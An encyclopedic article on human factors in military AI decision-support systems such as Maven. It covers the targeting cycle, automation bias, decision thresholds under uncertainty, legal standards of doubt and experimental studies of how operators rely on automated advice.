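# Human factors and operator training for AI decision-support systems in military settings

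## What military AI decision-support systems do and who uses them

An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that uses artificial intelligence to gather and interpret data and give a human decision-maker information or recommendations. Armed forces use these systems to sort intelligence, propose targets and draft plans, but people formally make the decisions. The term "operator" covers analysts who examine marked-up satellite images, targeting officers who build the case for a strike, legal advisers who review it and commanders who approve it.

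Militaries used computers to support decisions long before the current wave of AI, but the older tools followed fixed rules. One example in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) is a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and always returns the same answer for the same figures. The newer systems extract statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and it is often hard to trace how an input led to an output. Nadibaidze and colleagues are also wary of the word "support", because it presupposes that the software strengthens human judgment. In some of the cases they review, the software seems to have weakened that judgment.

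The literature has no settled definition of military AI decision-support systems. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, gives the most practical one. It lists six functions, using the Maven Smart System as its baseline. The US company Palantir makes Maven, and the US armed forces and NATO use it.

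| Function | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Collects and links data of many kinds in one continuously updated store | Sensor reports, imagery, positions of friendly units, weather, social media |
| Generate | Produces information fitted to one user's role | For an artillery officer: likely threats, their priority and the units best able to engage them |
| Enable | Lets users build their own displays, reports and workflows | A watch officer's screen for one assigned task |
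| Automate | Carries out steps that follow a decision | After a person approves, Maven sends target data and fire orders to artillery units |
| Share | Passes all or part of the store to other authorised users | A version with restricted material removed, for an ally |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with existing military systems | Maven's link to the system that controls US Army artillery fire |

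Only "generate" resembles advice in the ordinary sense. The other functions matter to the operator because they determine what the advice can be based on and how quickly an accepted recommendation becomes an order.

Unlike an AI-DSS, an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention once someone activates it. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, distinguish the two by how their errors lead to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by an AI-DSS leads to harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. Requiring a person to approve an action before it goes ahead is usually called having a human in the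 loop.

The same equipment can be a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon, depending on a setting. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the US Patriot air-defence system, which has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages by itself. Decision-support systems also vary widely, and *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) treats software that processes intelligence separately from software that nominates targets because they raise different problems. Most legal and policy discussion has nonetheless been about autonomous weapons, as Dorsey and Bo (2025) note in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*.

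### One target through the targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the sequence in which a military finds, checks, approves, strikes and assesses targets. *JP 3-60* (2018), a US joint doctrine manual, divides it into six phases, which can overlap: the commander's objectives and guidance, target development and prioritisation, capabilities analysis, the commander's decision and assignment of forces, mission planning and execution, and assessment. For example, a staff might use Maven to look for a mobile missile launcher at the edge of a town.

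Before anyone has seen the launcher, the commander approves a list of the most important targets, along with the standards a detection must meet to count as a target and guidance on how to attack each type. Software contributes little to these higher-order choices, and Blanchard and Bruun regard AI support for them as more an aspiration than a fact.

When a satellite photographs a town, a computer-vision model processes the image and might label an object as a launcher, marking it on the screen with a yellow box. CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes this process in its explainer *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* In the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, the whole staff sees such detections in real time, according to a targeting officer's 2023 account, the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. An imagery analyst accepts or rejects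 the label, and developers use those verdicts to improve the model.

An analyst can check an object that the model has marked, by eye and against other sensors, but a launcher that the model missed will probably stay unseen unless somebody has a reason to look there. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's imagery. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that classifiers can also give wrong labels high confidence scores, and that armed forces generally lack tools to warn the operator when an error is likely.

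An accepted detection goes to the targeting officer, who opens a target folder, a set of linked pages holding the intelligence, planning and legal information on one target. The software saves the most labour at this stage. In 2024, Maven drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded the project, recalled that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it. The officer can see whether the reports in the folder agree and how old each one is, but cannot see a source that nobody has connected to the system. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that officers trained to double-check may stop doing so because they believe the system has already done it.

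Proposed targets can go through two further checks, vetting and validation. Vetting tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. It is optional under *JP 3-60*, and the commander requests it from intelligence agencies when a target carries a high risk of mistaken identity or may have both civilian and military uses. *JP 3-60* advises against vetting every target, because that would take analysts away from the risky ones. The agencies' answer does not bind the commander. Validation then tests whether the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. A folder that describes a water tanker as a missile launcher could pass validation, since a launcher is a lawful target.

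How well the legal adviser can catch such an error depends on the procedure. In the Israeli military, according to an article in the law journal *JUSTICE*, legal advisers verify both the factual assertions about a target and the lawfulness of attacking it. An adviser can ask where a fact came from and whether it supports the conclusion, but cannot independently establish what the vehicle is from the folder alone. The checks can also be less separate in practice. In the XVIII Airborne Corps account, the artillery intelligence officer and the imagery analysts carry out both vetting and validation against lists the commander approved earlier, so the people who accepted the detection may also vet it.

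Next, Maven proposes and ranks units that could strike the launcher, and the officer compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The officer can question the ranking but depends on the units' reported positions and stocks being current. The commander receives the result and can judge whether the strike serves its purpose, ask for the original image, order vetting or refuse. Commanders cannot repeat the staff's work for each target on a long list. Once a person approves, the software passes the order to the guns.

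After the strike, analysts judge its effect from drone or satellite footage, again with help from software. They can see that the vehicle burned, but it may be harder to tell from above whether it was a launcher, and they will already expect one because of the label in the folder.

The older process also had hazards. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe air planners working from separate spreadsheets and slides that stop matching, so that a target one headquarters has moved to the no-strike list remains on another's attack list. A shared data store removes that hazard. CSIS goes further and says that Maven speeds up targeting without loss of rigour or judgment, but it cites only measures of speed and staff numbers. It would need a measure of errors to support that claim.

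### How operators misjudge advice

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, use the terms automation bias and complacency for two ways operators respond to automated advice. Automation bias is relying on a system's advice, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself, and so repeating the system's errors. For example, an analyst might accept the box a system has drawn around a launcher without enlarging the image. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants, as when a targeting officer opens one folder in fifty although one in ten contains an outdated report.

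Algorithm aversion means rejecting a system's advice when following it would give better results. For example, an officer who once saw the software mistake a bus for a launcher might now ignore all its detections, even though they are right more often than his own. Training that teaches officers only to distrust the system could make this more common.

Armed forces want calibrated reliance, which means following advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. For example, an analyst using a model trained on European winter imagery would accept clear detections over snow and discard doubtful ones over desert. To do this, the analyst needs some knowledge of where the model fails, which a label on a screen does not provide by itself.

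Situation awareness is knowing what is present, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A commander with situation awareness might know that a launcher stands outside the town, that it threatens a port and that its crew will probably move it after dark. A screen of accurate symbols can show what is present but leave the operator to work out the rest.

Automation bias leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, the operator follows wrong advice, such as approving a strike on a water tanker that the system misidentified as a launcher. In an error of omission, the operator misses something because the system did not flag it, such as a real launcher under trees. A wrong nomination passes through the analyst, the targeting officer, often a lawyer, and the commander, any of whom might stop it, but none of them reviews a launcher that the software never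 flagged.

A target nomination can also omit information. If the display shows no civilians near the launcher, there may be none, or no sensor may have covered the area. An officer who assumes the area is empty can approve a strike that kills people the system never detected.

### How widely armed forces use them

Maven's spread is the best documented. The XVIII Airborne Corps first tried it in August 2020, with poor results, but by 2022 had made it central to its targeting. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of that corps, is the source of the often-repeated comparison between 20 staff using Maven and some 2,000 in a 2003 targeting cell. In 2025 the head of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency reported 20,000 active users. By early 2026 every US combatant command, the headquarters that direct American operations by region or function, had Maven licences.

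The war with Iran then accelerated the growth. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 that September. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at every level of its covered commands from 1 October. Mazol's totals include all types of user and do not show how many people vet or approve targets.

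NATO's version of the Maven Smart System reached what the alliance calls full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026. The date sometimes appears as August, when the alliance's training centre in Norway reposted the announcement as *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). The system's director, Colonel Arnel David, said in SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* that it has more than 10,000 users.

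Officers have gained access to these systems faster than they have become familiar with them. In March a vice admiral at one NATO headquarters told Janes, a defence publisher, that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". In November, in Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, David complained of a "frozen middle" of officers of about his own rank who prefer their slides. Their reluctance counts as algorithm aversion only if the system's advice was better than their own.

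Other armed forces have their own systems. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco name Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and report that China is experimenting.

Much of the work is unrelated to choosing targets. The Pentagon now uses Maven for data on logistics, supply chains, readiness and budgets, according to a report on remarks by its chief AI officer (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose two more uses: ammunition resupply for artillery and the air tasking cycle, the 72-hour process by which planners match targets with weapons, aircraft, crews and refuelling tankers. They compare the cycle's scheduling stage to parcel delivery and think software could draft in minutes what now takes many hours, with experienced planners still choosing the weapons. The main obstacle they see is data, much of which is kept in individual units' spreadsheets.

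In targeting, staff can use the time that software saves to check targets more carefully or to process more of them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco fear that leaders who see information move so quickly will underestimate how many people and how much time judgment still requires. Their fear has some basis, because Probasco's study gave the ultimate goal as helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, a figure quoted in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. At that rate, one person would have 3.6 seconds for each decision. If a cell of 20 people divided the decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, and nobody would be left to check a colleague's.

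Blanchard and Bruun argue that reducing the risk of an AI-DSS has to centre on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard a wrong output. Writing a right to refuse into a procedure is much easier than specifying what the analyst, the targeting officer, the lawyer and the commander must each know, see and have time to do for their approval to be a real check.

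## How the costs of error set the standard for following advice

How sure an operator must be before following a system's advice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. An operator who acts may be treating something harmless as a threat (a false alarm), and one who holds back may be failing to recognise a real threat (a miss). Both mistakes have happened in air defence. The USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988, and in 1991 a Patriot battery failed to engage a missile that hit a barracks at Dhahran.

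Let p be the probability that a contact, meaning an object on a sensor display, is hostile. If the operator acts, the contact is harmless with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). The expected cost of holding back is p × C(miss). If correct choices cost nothing, acting is cheaper when

p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, and it depends only on the ratio of the two costs. The threshold is 0.5 when the costs are equal, 0.9 when a false alarm costs nine times as much as a miss, and 0.1 when a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm.

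Doctors can use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick person and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. The paper also reports that clinicians have not used the formula widely, because its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors act on. It suggests that one reason for this gap is that people weigh the harm of a treatment differently from the harm of a disease. The formula is therefore a standard for judging decisions, but a poor guide to what operators will do unprompted.

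Correct decisions usually involve some harm too. An example in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* assigns 95 units of harm to an undetected disease, 5 to a needless intervention, and 15 to a disease that doctors find and treat. Treatment therefore prevents 80 units of harm instead of 95, which raises the threshold for intervening from 5 per cent to about 6. The rise could be much larger for a strike. If hitting a real missile launcher would also kill the family next door, a correct strike has less benefit, and the operator needs more certainty to justify it. The law deals with those deaths under a separate rule, proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage.

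### A worked example

Suppose an aid monitors 1,000 contacts, of which 20 are hostile, a base rate of 2 per cent. The aid flags 95 per cent of the hostile contacts (19) and 5 per cent of the 980 harmless ones (49). Of its 68 alerts, 19 are correct, or 28 per cent. An operator who has heard only that the aid is "95 per cent accurate" would probably expect a much higher share of its alerts to be correct.

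If a false alarm is nine times as harmful as a miss, a 28 per cent probability of a real threat is well below the 90 per cent threshold, and the operator should not act on the alert alone. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 10 per cent and the operator should act. Acting can mean anything from sending a crew to shelter to firing a missile. The harm from a false alarm depends on the action, so each action has its own threshold, and the same alert can be enough to justify sheltering but far from enough to justify firing.

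Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions from noisy evidence, explains what a developer can and cannot change about such an aid. It separates sensitivity from the response criterion. Sensitivity (d′) measures how far apart, in standard deviations, the evidence from the two kinds of case lies. The response criterion is how strong the evidence must be before the person or machine answers yes. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives the example of two people trying to recognise faces they have seen before. One recognises 84 per cent of the old faces and mistakes 16 per cent of the new ones for old. The other's rates are 98 and 50 per cent. The second person gets fewer answers right overall because they say yes on weaker evidence, but both have a d′ of 2.0.

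The aid in the worked example has a d′ of about 3.3. Its developer could make the criterion stricter without improving the sensor. If the evidence follows two normal curves of equal width, a criterion that only 0.1 per cent of harmless contacts exceed would cut the share of hostile contacts flagged from 95 to about 58 per cent. The aid would then raise about 13 alerts, roughly 92 per cent of them right, and miss 8 of the 20 hostile contacts. The total cost of errors per 1,000 contacts would be:

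| Policy | False alarm costs 9, miss costs 1 | False alarm costs 1, miss costs 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Act on no alerts | 20 | 180 |
| Act on every alert, original criterion | 442 | 58 |
| Act on every alert, strict criterion | 17 | 77 |

Of the three criteria, the strict one is best when false alarms are worse than misses, and the original one is best when misses are worse. Two units could run the same software with different settings, and an officer who moved between them would then need to respond very differently to identical alerts.

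The figure of 58 also assumes that operators keep responding to alerts even though 72 per cent of them are wrong, but people tend to stop. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* calls this the cry-wolf effect and cites Sorkin and Woods (1985), who showed that a person with an aid may outperform the person alone only when the aid's false alarm rate is fairly low. A developer who loosens the criterion to catch every threat may produce an aid that operators ignore.

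### When a second look helps

Armed forces usually have a person check a doubtful alert. The value of the check depends on whether the person's mistakes are independent of the machine's.

Suppose an analyst re-examines all 68 alerts, is as accurate as the aid and makes mistakes unrelated to the aid's. The analyst would confirm about 18 of the 19 hostile contacts and two or three of the 49 harmless ones. The share of alerts that are right would rise from 28 per cent to 88 per cent of those confirmed, just short of a threshold of 0.9. Another independent check would raise the share to 99 per cent.

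Now suppose that half of the 49 false alarms come from old entries in a shared database, which still lists some civilian depots as military. An analyst who relies on the same entries will confirm all of those. Only 41 per cent of confirmed alerts would then be right, and if every false alarm came from the database, the figure would stay at about 28 per cent. Even a careful, unhurried analyst with no automation bias could make these errors, and more attention would not help, because the mistake is in the data. Similarly, if a targeting officer, a lawyer and a commander all read the same target folder, their three approvals may rest on a single source.

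The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report on military decision support, and in its observations on the report recommends designing systems so that users can cross-check an output against other information. It also warns that when a system merges several analyses into one output, the user may be able to decide only whether to trust it. Merging also makes it harder to see which parts of the case are independent.

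Checking takes time, and delay can do harm. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds in the probability of disease for a doctor who could order a further test. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold and treat above the upper one, in both cases without testing. The test is worth its risks only between the two thresholds, where its result could change the decision.

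The worked example shows how easily delay can cancel the benefit of a check. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, acting at once on all 68 alerts costs 49 units in false alarms. Waiting for the independent analyst cuts the cost of errors to about 11. However, some hostile contacts may attack while the analyst is still looking, and the saving is lost if about 23 per cent of those the analyst would have confirmed do so. If half the false alarms come from data the analyst shares with the machine, the saving is lost at only 9 per cent. A check that relies on the machine's own data is less accurate, so it justifies a shorter wait.

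Delay may have almost no downside when the target of a planned strike is a building that will still be there tomorrow. The ICRC notes that militaries already recognise slowing down, or "tactical patience", as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

### Military and commercial errors compared

The stakes in commercial decision support range from trivial to life-and-death. The table compares a shop's product recommendations and a car's collision warnings with military target nomination.

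| | Shoe recommendation | Collision warning | Target nomination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people undo the error? | Yes, by returning the shoes | Usually after needless braking, not after a crash | Not after a wrong strike, nor after an attack that a miss allowed |
| Who bears the harm? | The customer and the shop | The driver, passengers and other road users | Civilians bear many of the false alarms; troops and the people they protect bear the misses |
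| Base rate | Easy for the shop to measure | Very low | Varies with place and day, often unknown |
| Feedback | Sales and returns within weeks | The driver usually sees at once whether there was a hazard | Slow and incomplete |
| Deliberate deception | Some, such as fake reviews | Rare | Normal |
| Stability of conditions | Tastes drift | Roads change slowly | Can change overnight |

Low base rates also occur outside war. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, point out that imminent collisions are so rare that even a sensitive alarm will give mostly false warnings, which drivers dislike. Car designers and air-defence officers face much the same problem in this respect.

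The larger difference is who bears the harm. Djulbegovic and colleagues discuss patients who have had a blood clot and are considering drugs that prevent another but can cause serious bleeding. Their model lets the patient decide how heavily to weigh bleeding against clotting, which makes sense because the patient would suffer either one. A firm that harms its customers may have to compensate them, so it bears some of the cost of the threshold it chose. But people living beside a suspected launcher have no say in how their deaths are weighed against the launcher's escape. An officer who counted only losses on his own side would set the threshold too low, and he might not notice.

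Calculating a figure like the 28 per cent requires feedback on which alerts were wrong. A shop can get this from its sales records, but after a strike somebody has to investigate who died, and the US system for doing so has weakened. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon cut key civilian protection staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026) reports that the US military has also not accounted for dozens of victims from 2025. If false alarms go uncounted, a targeting system will look more accurate than it is to both its developers and its operators.

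Fraudsters try to deceive banks too, but banks can often refund a customer, and they collect many confirmed fraud cases to learn from. The ICRC warns that in war an enemy's deceptive behaviour can quickly make training data obsolete, and some methods of fooling a machine-learning model leave no sign that a human operator would notice.

Even without deception, the chance that an alert is correct can change when the operator moves, because the share of hostile contacts differs from place to place. Where 30 per cent of contacts are hostile instead of 2 per cent, the aid in the worked example would be right in 89 per cent of its alerts. An officer who learned to trust the aid at the front would be relying on experience that no longer applied in a busy port, where fewer contacts are hostile.

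Errors in military supply and maintenance generally do less harm than errors in targeting, which Blanchard and Bruun single out as a high-risk application. If software wrongly predicts that a truck's pump will fail, a mechanic replaces a good pump, and the workshop can check its records to see how often that happens. Mechanics who treated these predictions with the caution that suits target nominations would reject much useful advice. Ammunition supply under fire is harder to classify, because a wrong forecast can leave a unit unable to defend itself.

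### Whether lives fit on one scale

The formula requires the costs of killing a civilian and of letting an attacker escape to be expressed in the same unit. Many people think that no such unit exists, or that anyone who uses one misunderstands why killing an innocent person is wrong.

Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, rejects pure balancing of costs for this kind of reason. He argues that a soldier may not intentionally kill anyone the soldier believes to be a civilian, or does not reasonably believe to be a combatant. Above that minimum, the certainty required varies with the costs of error and reflects a moral difference between killing people and failing to save them. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) replies that the minimum should be a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the target is more likely than not to be a combatant. It also argues that applying the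 difference between doing and allowing harm again above the minimum would count it twice.

A defender of the formula can answer that any rule for acting implies some threshold. An officer who refuses to assign a value to lives, but approves strikes at 90 per cent certainty and rejects them at 80, is acting as if a false alarm were between four and nine times as bad as a miss. By the same reasoning, an officer who follows the preponderance standard is acting as if the two mistakes were equally bad, which is a surprising result for a rule meant to protect civilians.

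The answer holds against anyone who hopes to avoid thresholds altogether, and a staff can also use it to notice when two officers are applying very different standards. It does not show that costs alone should set the threshold. In the worked example, a high enough cost for misses justifies acting on a contact that is 72 per cent likely to be harmless. But if acting means killing a person, Haque's rule and the preponderance rule both forbid it, however high that cost.

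Another gap in the formula is that it treats a probability of 0.9 the same whether it comes from thousands of tested cases or from one blurred image in conditions new to the model. An operator should treat the two differently, at least when there is time to find out more. According to Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Haque also requires evidence strong enough to support any belief at all. The formula is easier to justify when the evidence meets a minimum like Haque's, and for choices such as taking another look or moving out of range, where a false alarm kills nobody.

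### Doubt in the law of armed conflict

Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, an attacker in doubt about whether a person is a civilian must consider that person a civilian. Under Article 52, an attacker in doubt must presume that a house, school or other object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is not in military use. The treaty binds 174 states, according to Michael Schmitt's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023), but not the United States.

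States have never applied the rule literally, which would mean forbidding an attack whenever any doubt remained, a threshold of 1. Schmitt and Schauss describe how the drafters argued over the wording and did not settle how much doubt the rule requires. The drafters rejected, for instance, a proposal from Belgium and the United Kingdom to presume civilian status until there were reasonable grounds to think the person was about to commit a hostile act. When Britain and France later ratified the treaty, they declared that the presumption did not override a commander's duty to protect his troops or preserve the military situation.

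In practice, states express the standard in phrases. The British manual protects a person in cases of "substantial doubt", US forces in Iraq needed "reasonable certainty", and US policy in 2013 for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields required "near certainty", which was stricter than the law. The legal scholar Geoffrey Corn has proposed a series of increasingly strict standards borrowed from US constitutional law. As Schmitt and Schauss describe it, his proposal would require reasonable suspicion for enemy troops and equipment, probable cause for objects normally in civilian use, and a preponderance of the evidence for civilians taking part in the fighting.

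The United States long rejected a legal presumption of civilian status. According to the earlier edition of its Law of War Manual, which Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts quote in another Articles of War post, a presumption could encourage fighters to hide among civilians and so put more civilians at risk. In *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* (2023), the Department of Defense announced a duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Brian Cox, a retired army lawyer, objected in an Articles of War post that the revision does not state how much certainty overcomes the presumption. He argued that targeting almost always involves some doubt, so a lawyer cannot give useful advice without knowing how much is too much. Corn makes a similar complaint in a post for Articles of War.

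The revised manual lists circumstances that may affect what is reasonable: the time and resources available, the risk to civilians from a wrong decision, the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage. These correspond closely to the burden of checking and the consequences of a false alarm or a miss. Schmitt accepts the implication that a more valuable target justifies acting with more uncertainty. He and Schauss set out their approach in formulae but warn against applying them mechanically.

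So the claim that every rule implies a threshold also holds for the law, if the threshold can vary with the circumstances. Unlike the formula, the presumption makes holding back the default and requires information about the particular person or building before an attack. Schmitt and Schauss find general agreement that speculation is never enough, however valuable the target. An officer who knows only that most vehicles on a road that week belonged to the enemy has a high base rate but no information about the particular vehicle in front of him.

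An AI-DSS can make this distinction hard to see, because its score may combine evidence about the target with patterns from other cases. A legal adviser who sees a score of "0.9" needs to ask how much of it comes from evidence about the target, and how often scores of 0.9 have proved right in similar conditions. Even with good answers, two advisers may differ over whether the remaining doubt is "substantial". A staff can measure that difference by giving its officers the same past cases, with known outcomes, and recording the point at which each begins to approve.

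## Laboratory and clinical studies of people using automated advice

A person reviewing an automated alert can improve on it only by checking other information. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have measured how often people do this, mostly using students at simulated control panels. Medical researchers now study the same question with doctors reading real scans, for which a biopsy or later diagnosis often shows whether the doctor or the software was right.

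### Silent failures and wrong instructions

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known experiment on automation bias, and Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. Most of their attention went to keeping a marker on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and displayed the response to make. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always right.

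The table shows how many events the average student in each group handled correctly. The third-row figure for unaided students comes from subtracting the other rows from the total.

| | Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid correct | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

In a study by Skitka and colleagues, students with an automated aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent. Those with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. They still did better across all 100 events. The abstract states that the unaided students did better, but that is true only of the 12 events where the aid failed.

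With the aid, the students responded correctly to about 11 more of the events where it worked and about 6 fewer of the 12 where it failed. The aid would do more harm than good if an error on one of those 12 events did more than 1.8 times as much harm as an error elsewhere. The net gain would also disappear if the aid failed at 20 events in 100 and the students behaved the same way.

On average, the students thought the aid was about 82 per cent reliable, when the true figure was 94 per cent both for announcing events and for giving correct instructions, so overrating it does not explain why they followed it. Following wrong instructions correlated most strongly (0.66) with agreeing that the aid let them offload responsibility for the task. An officer who says he distrusts the software may therefore still rely on it heavily, and a questionnaire about trust would not detect this.

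The aided students tracked the target no better than the unaided group did, and they rated the work as equally hard. If they chose to stop watching the gauges so they could concentrate on the joystick, they gained nothing measurable from it.

Skitka then tested whether a second person would help by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The second member of each pair shared the monitoring but also had multiplication problems to solve. On average, the crews missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Neither having a second person nor adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made a detectable difference. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed, but not the number of events they missed.

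Both members of a pair could see gauges that were independent of the aid and always accurate. The previous section's calculation of the value of a second check assumed that the analyst would examine the independent evidence, but people in these pairs often did not.

### Attention, searching and understanding

Competing tasks are the best-supported explanation for why people miss automation failures. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had students track a target and manage fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. When the system's reliability stayed constant, the students detected about 33 per cent of its failures. When its reliability alternated between high and low, they detected about 82 per cent. Students who only had to monitor the engines detected nearly all the failures.

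A demonstration in which an officer monitors only the AI-DSS could therefore greatly overstate how many errors the same officer would catch during an operation, while also handling radio traffic and answering a commander's questions. The result for constant reliability is also awkward for developers, who want their products to behave consistently.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed this work and argued that complacency and automation bias overlap because in both, people's attention moves away from the evidence needed to check the machine. They found both in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice alone does not remove complacency and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The last conclusion is too strong if it means that training has no effect, since explaining the errors reduced one kind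 of error in Skitka's experiment.

An experiment in Berlin recorded what people looked at before they accepted wrong advice. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system, similar to a spacecraft's, and repaired its faults with the help of an automated diagnostic aid. They could check each diagnosis by clicking on tanks, valves and graphs, and the experimenters had explicitly warned them to do so. After a long run of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Of the 16 students who encountered this failure during the day, 7 followed the wrong diagnosis.

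The seven who missed the error had opened 62 per cent of the readings they needed to test the wrong diagnosis, while the nine who caught it had opened all of them. The seven had also been checking less and less while the aid was right. It looks as if they stopped searching before they reached the reading that contradicted the diagnosis. A targeting system can record the same behaviour, such as whether an officer opened the original image before approving a folder.

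The officer could open the image and still not take it in. Parasuraman and Manzey also discuss people who look at the contradictory information and follow the aid anyway. They may have looked without paying attention, or noticed the conflict and given more weight to what the aid reported. Requiring the officer to open every document addresses the shortened search but not these errors.

People who only monitor a process can also lose track of what it means. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had students make navigation decisions with different amounts of help from an expert system, and then took the help away. Students who had worked under full automation took longer to decide afterwards. They had lost part of their situation awareness, in that they could report the facts about as well as the other students but understood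 less well what the facts meant.

The equivalent in a headquarters could be an officer who can read every unit's position on the screen but cannot say why the software ranked one of them first. He would probably notice if a symbol vanished, but would find it harder to spot that a change of mission had made the ranking wrong.

### Whether more automation makes failures worse

Information automation collects or organises facts and leaves the choice to the person, while decision automation ranks the options or recommends one. *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) compared the two in a task similar to the step in which Maven ranks units that could strike a target. Eighteen students chose which friendly unit should engage which enemy unit. The information aid listed the possible pairings with the relevant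 facts. Of the three decision aids, one ranked the pairings, one narrowed them down and one gave only the best choice.

Participants decided faster when the automation was correct. When the aids were right 80 per cent of the time, their errors reduced accuracy more with the decision aids than with the information aid. When they were right only 60 per cent of the time, errors reduced accuracy with both kinds. Rovira and colleagues therefore advised designers who cannot guarantee perfect recommendations to give users information, or at least a way to inspect the raw data. Eighteen people are too few to estimate how large the difference would be elsewhere, but the result is consistent with the Berlin study, in which students needed access to the underlying readings to catch a wrong diagnosis.

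Human-factors researchers call the wider pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that a taller tree falls further. More automation improves results while it works but leaves people worse placed when it fails. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments supports this. It used Kendall's tau, which is +1 if a measure rises with every increase in automation, −1 if it falls with every increase and 0 if there is no consistent relation. The average was +0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance when people had to take over the task after a breakdown, −0.29 for situation awareness and −0.24 for workload, meaning that people tended to have somewhat less work as automation increased.

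The pattern was much stronger in the six experiments that compared help with information against help with choosing an action. The averages in those experiments were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for how well people took the task back. The second figure is the usual evidence for a critical boundary between informing people and recommending actions to them, but it comes from only two of the six experiments, both of which used the Berlin life-support simulation.

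Few of the original experiments reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis ranked conditions by whether their differences were statistically significant. An experiment too small to detect a real difference therefore counted as showing none. The averages show the direction of an effect but not its size, so a commander cannot use them to estimate how many extra errors to expect.

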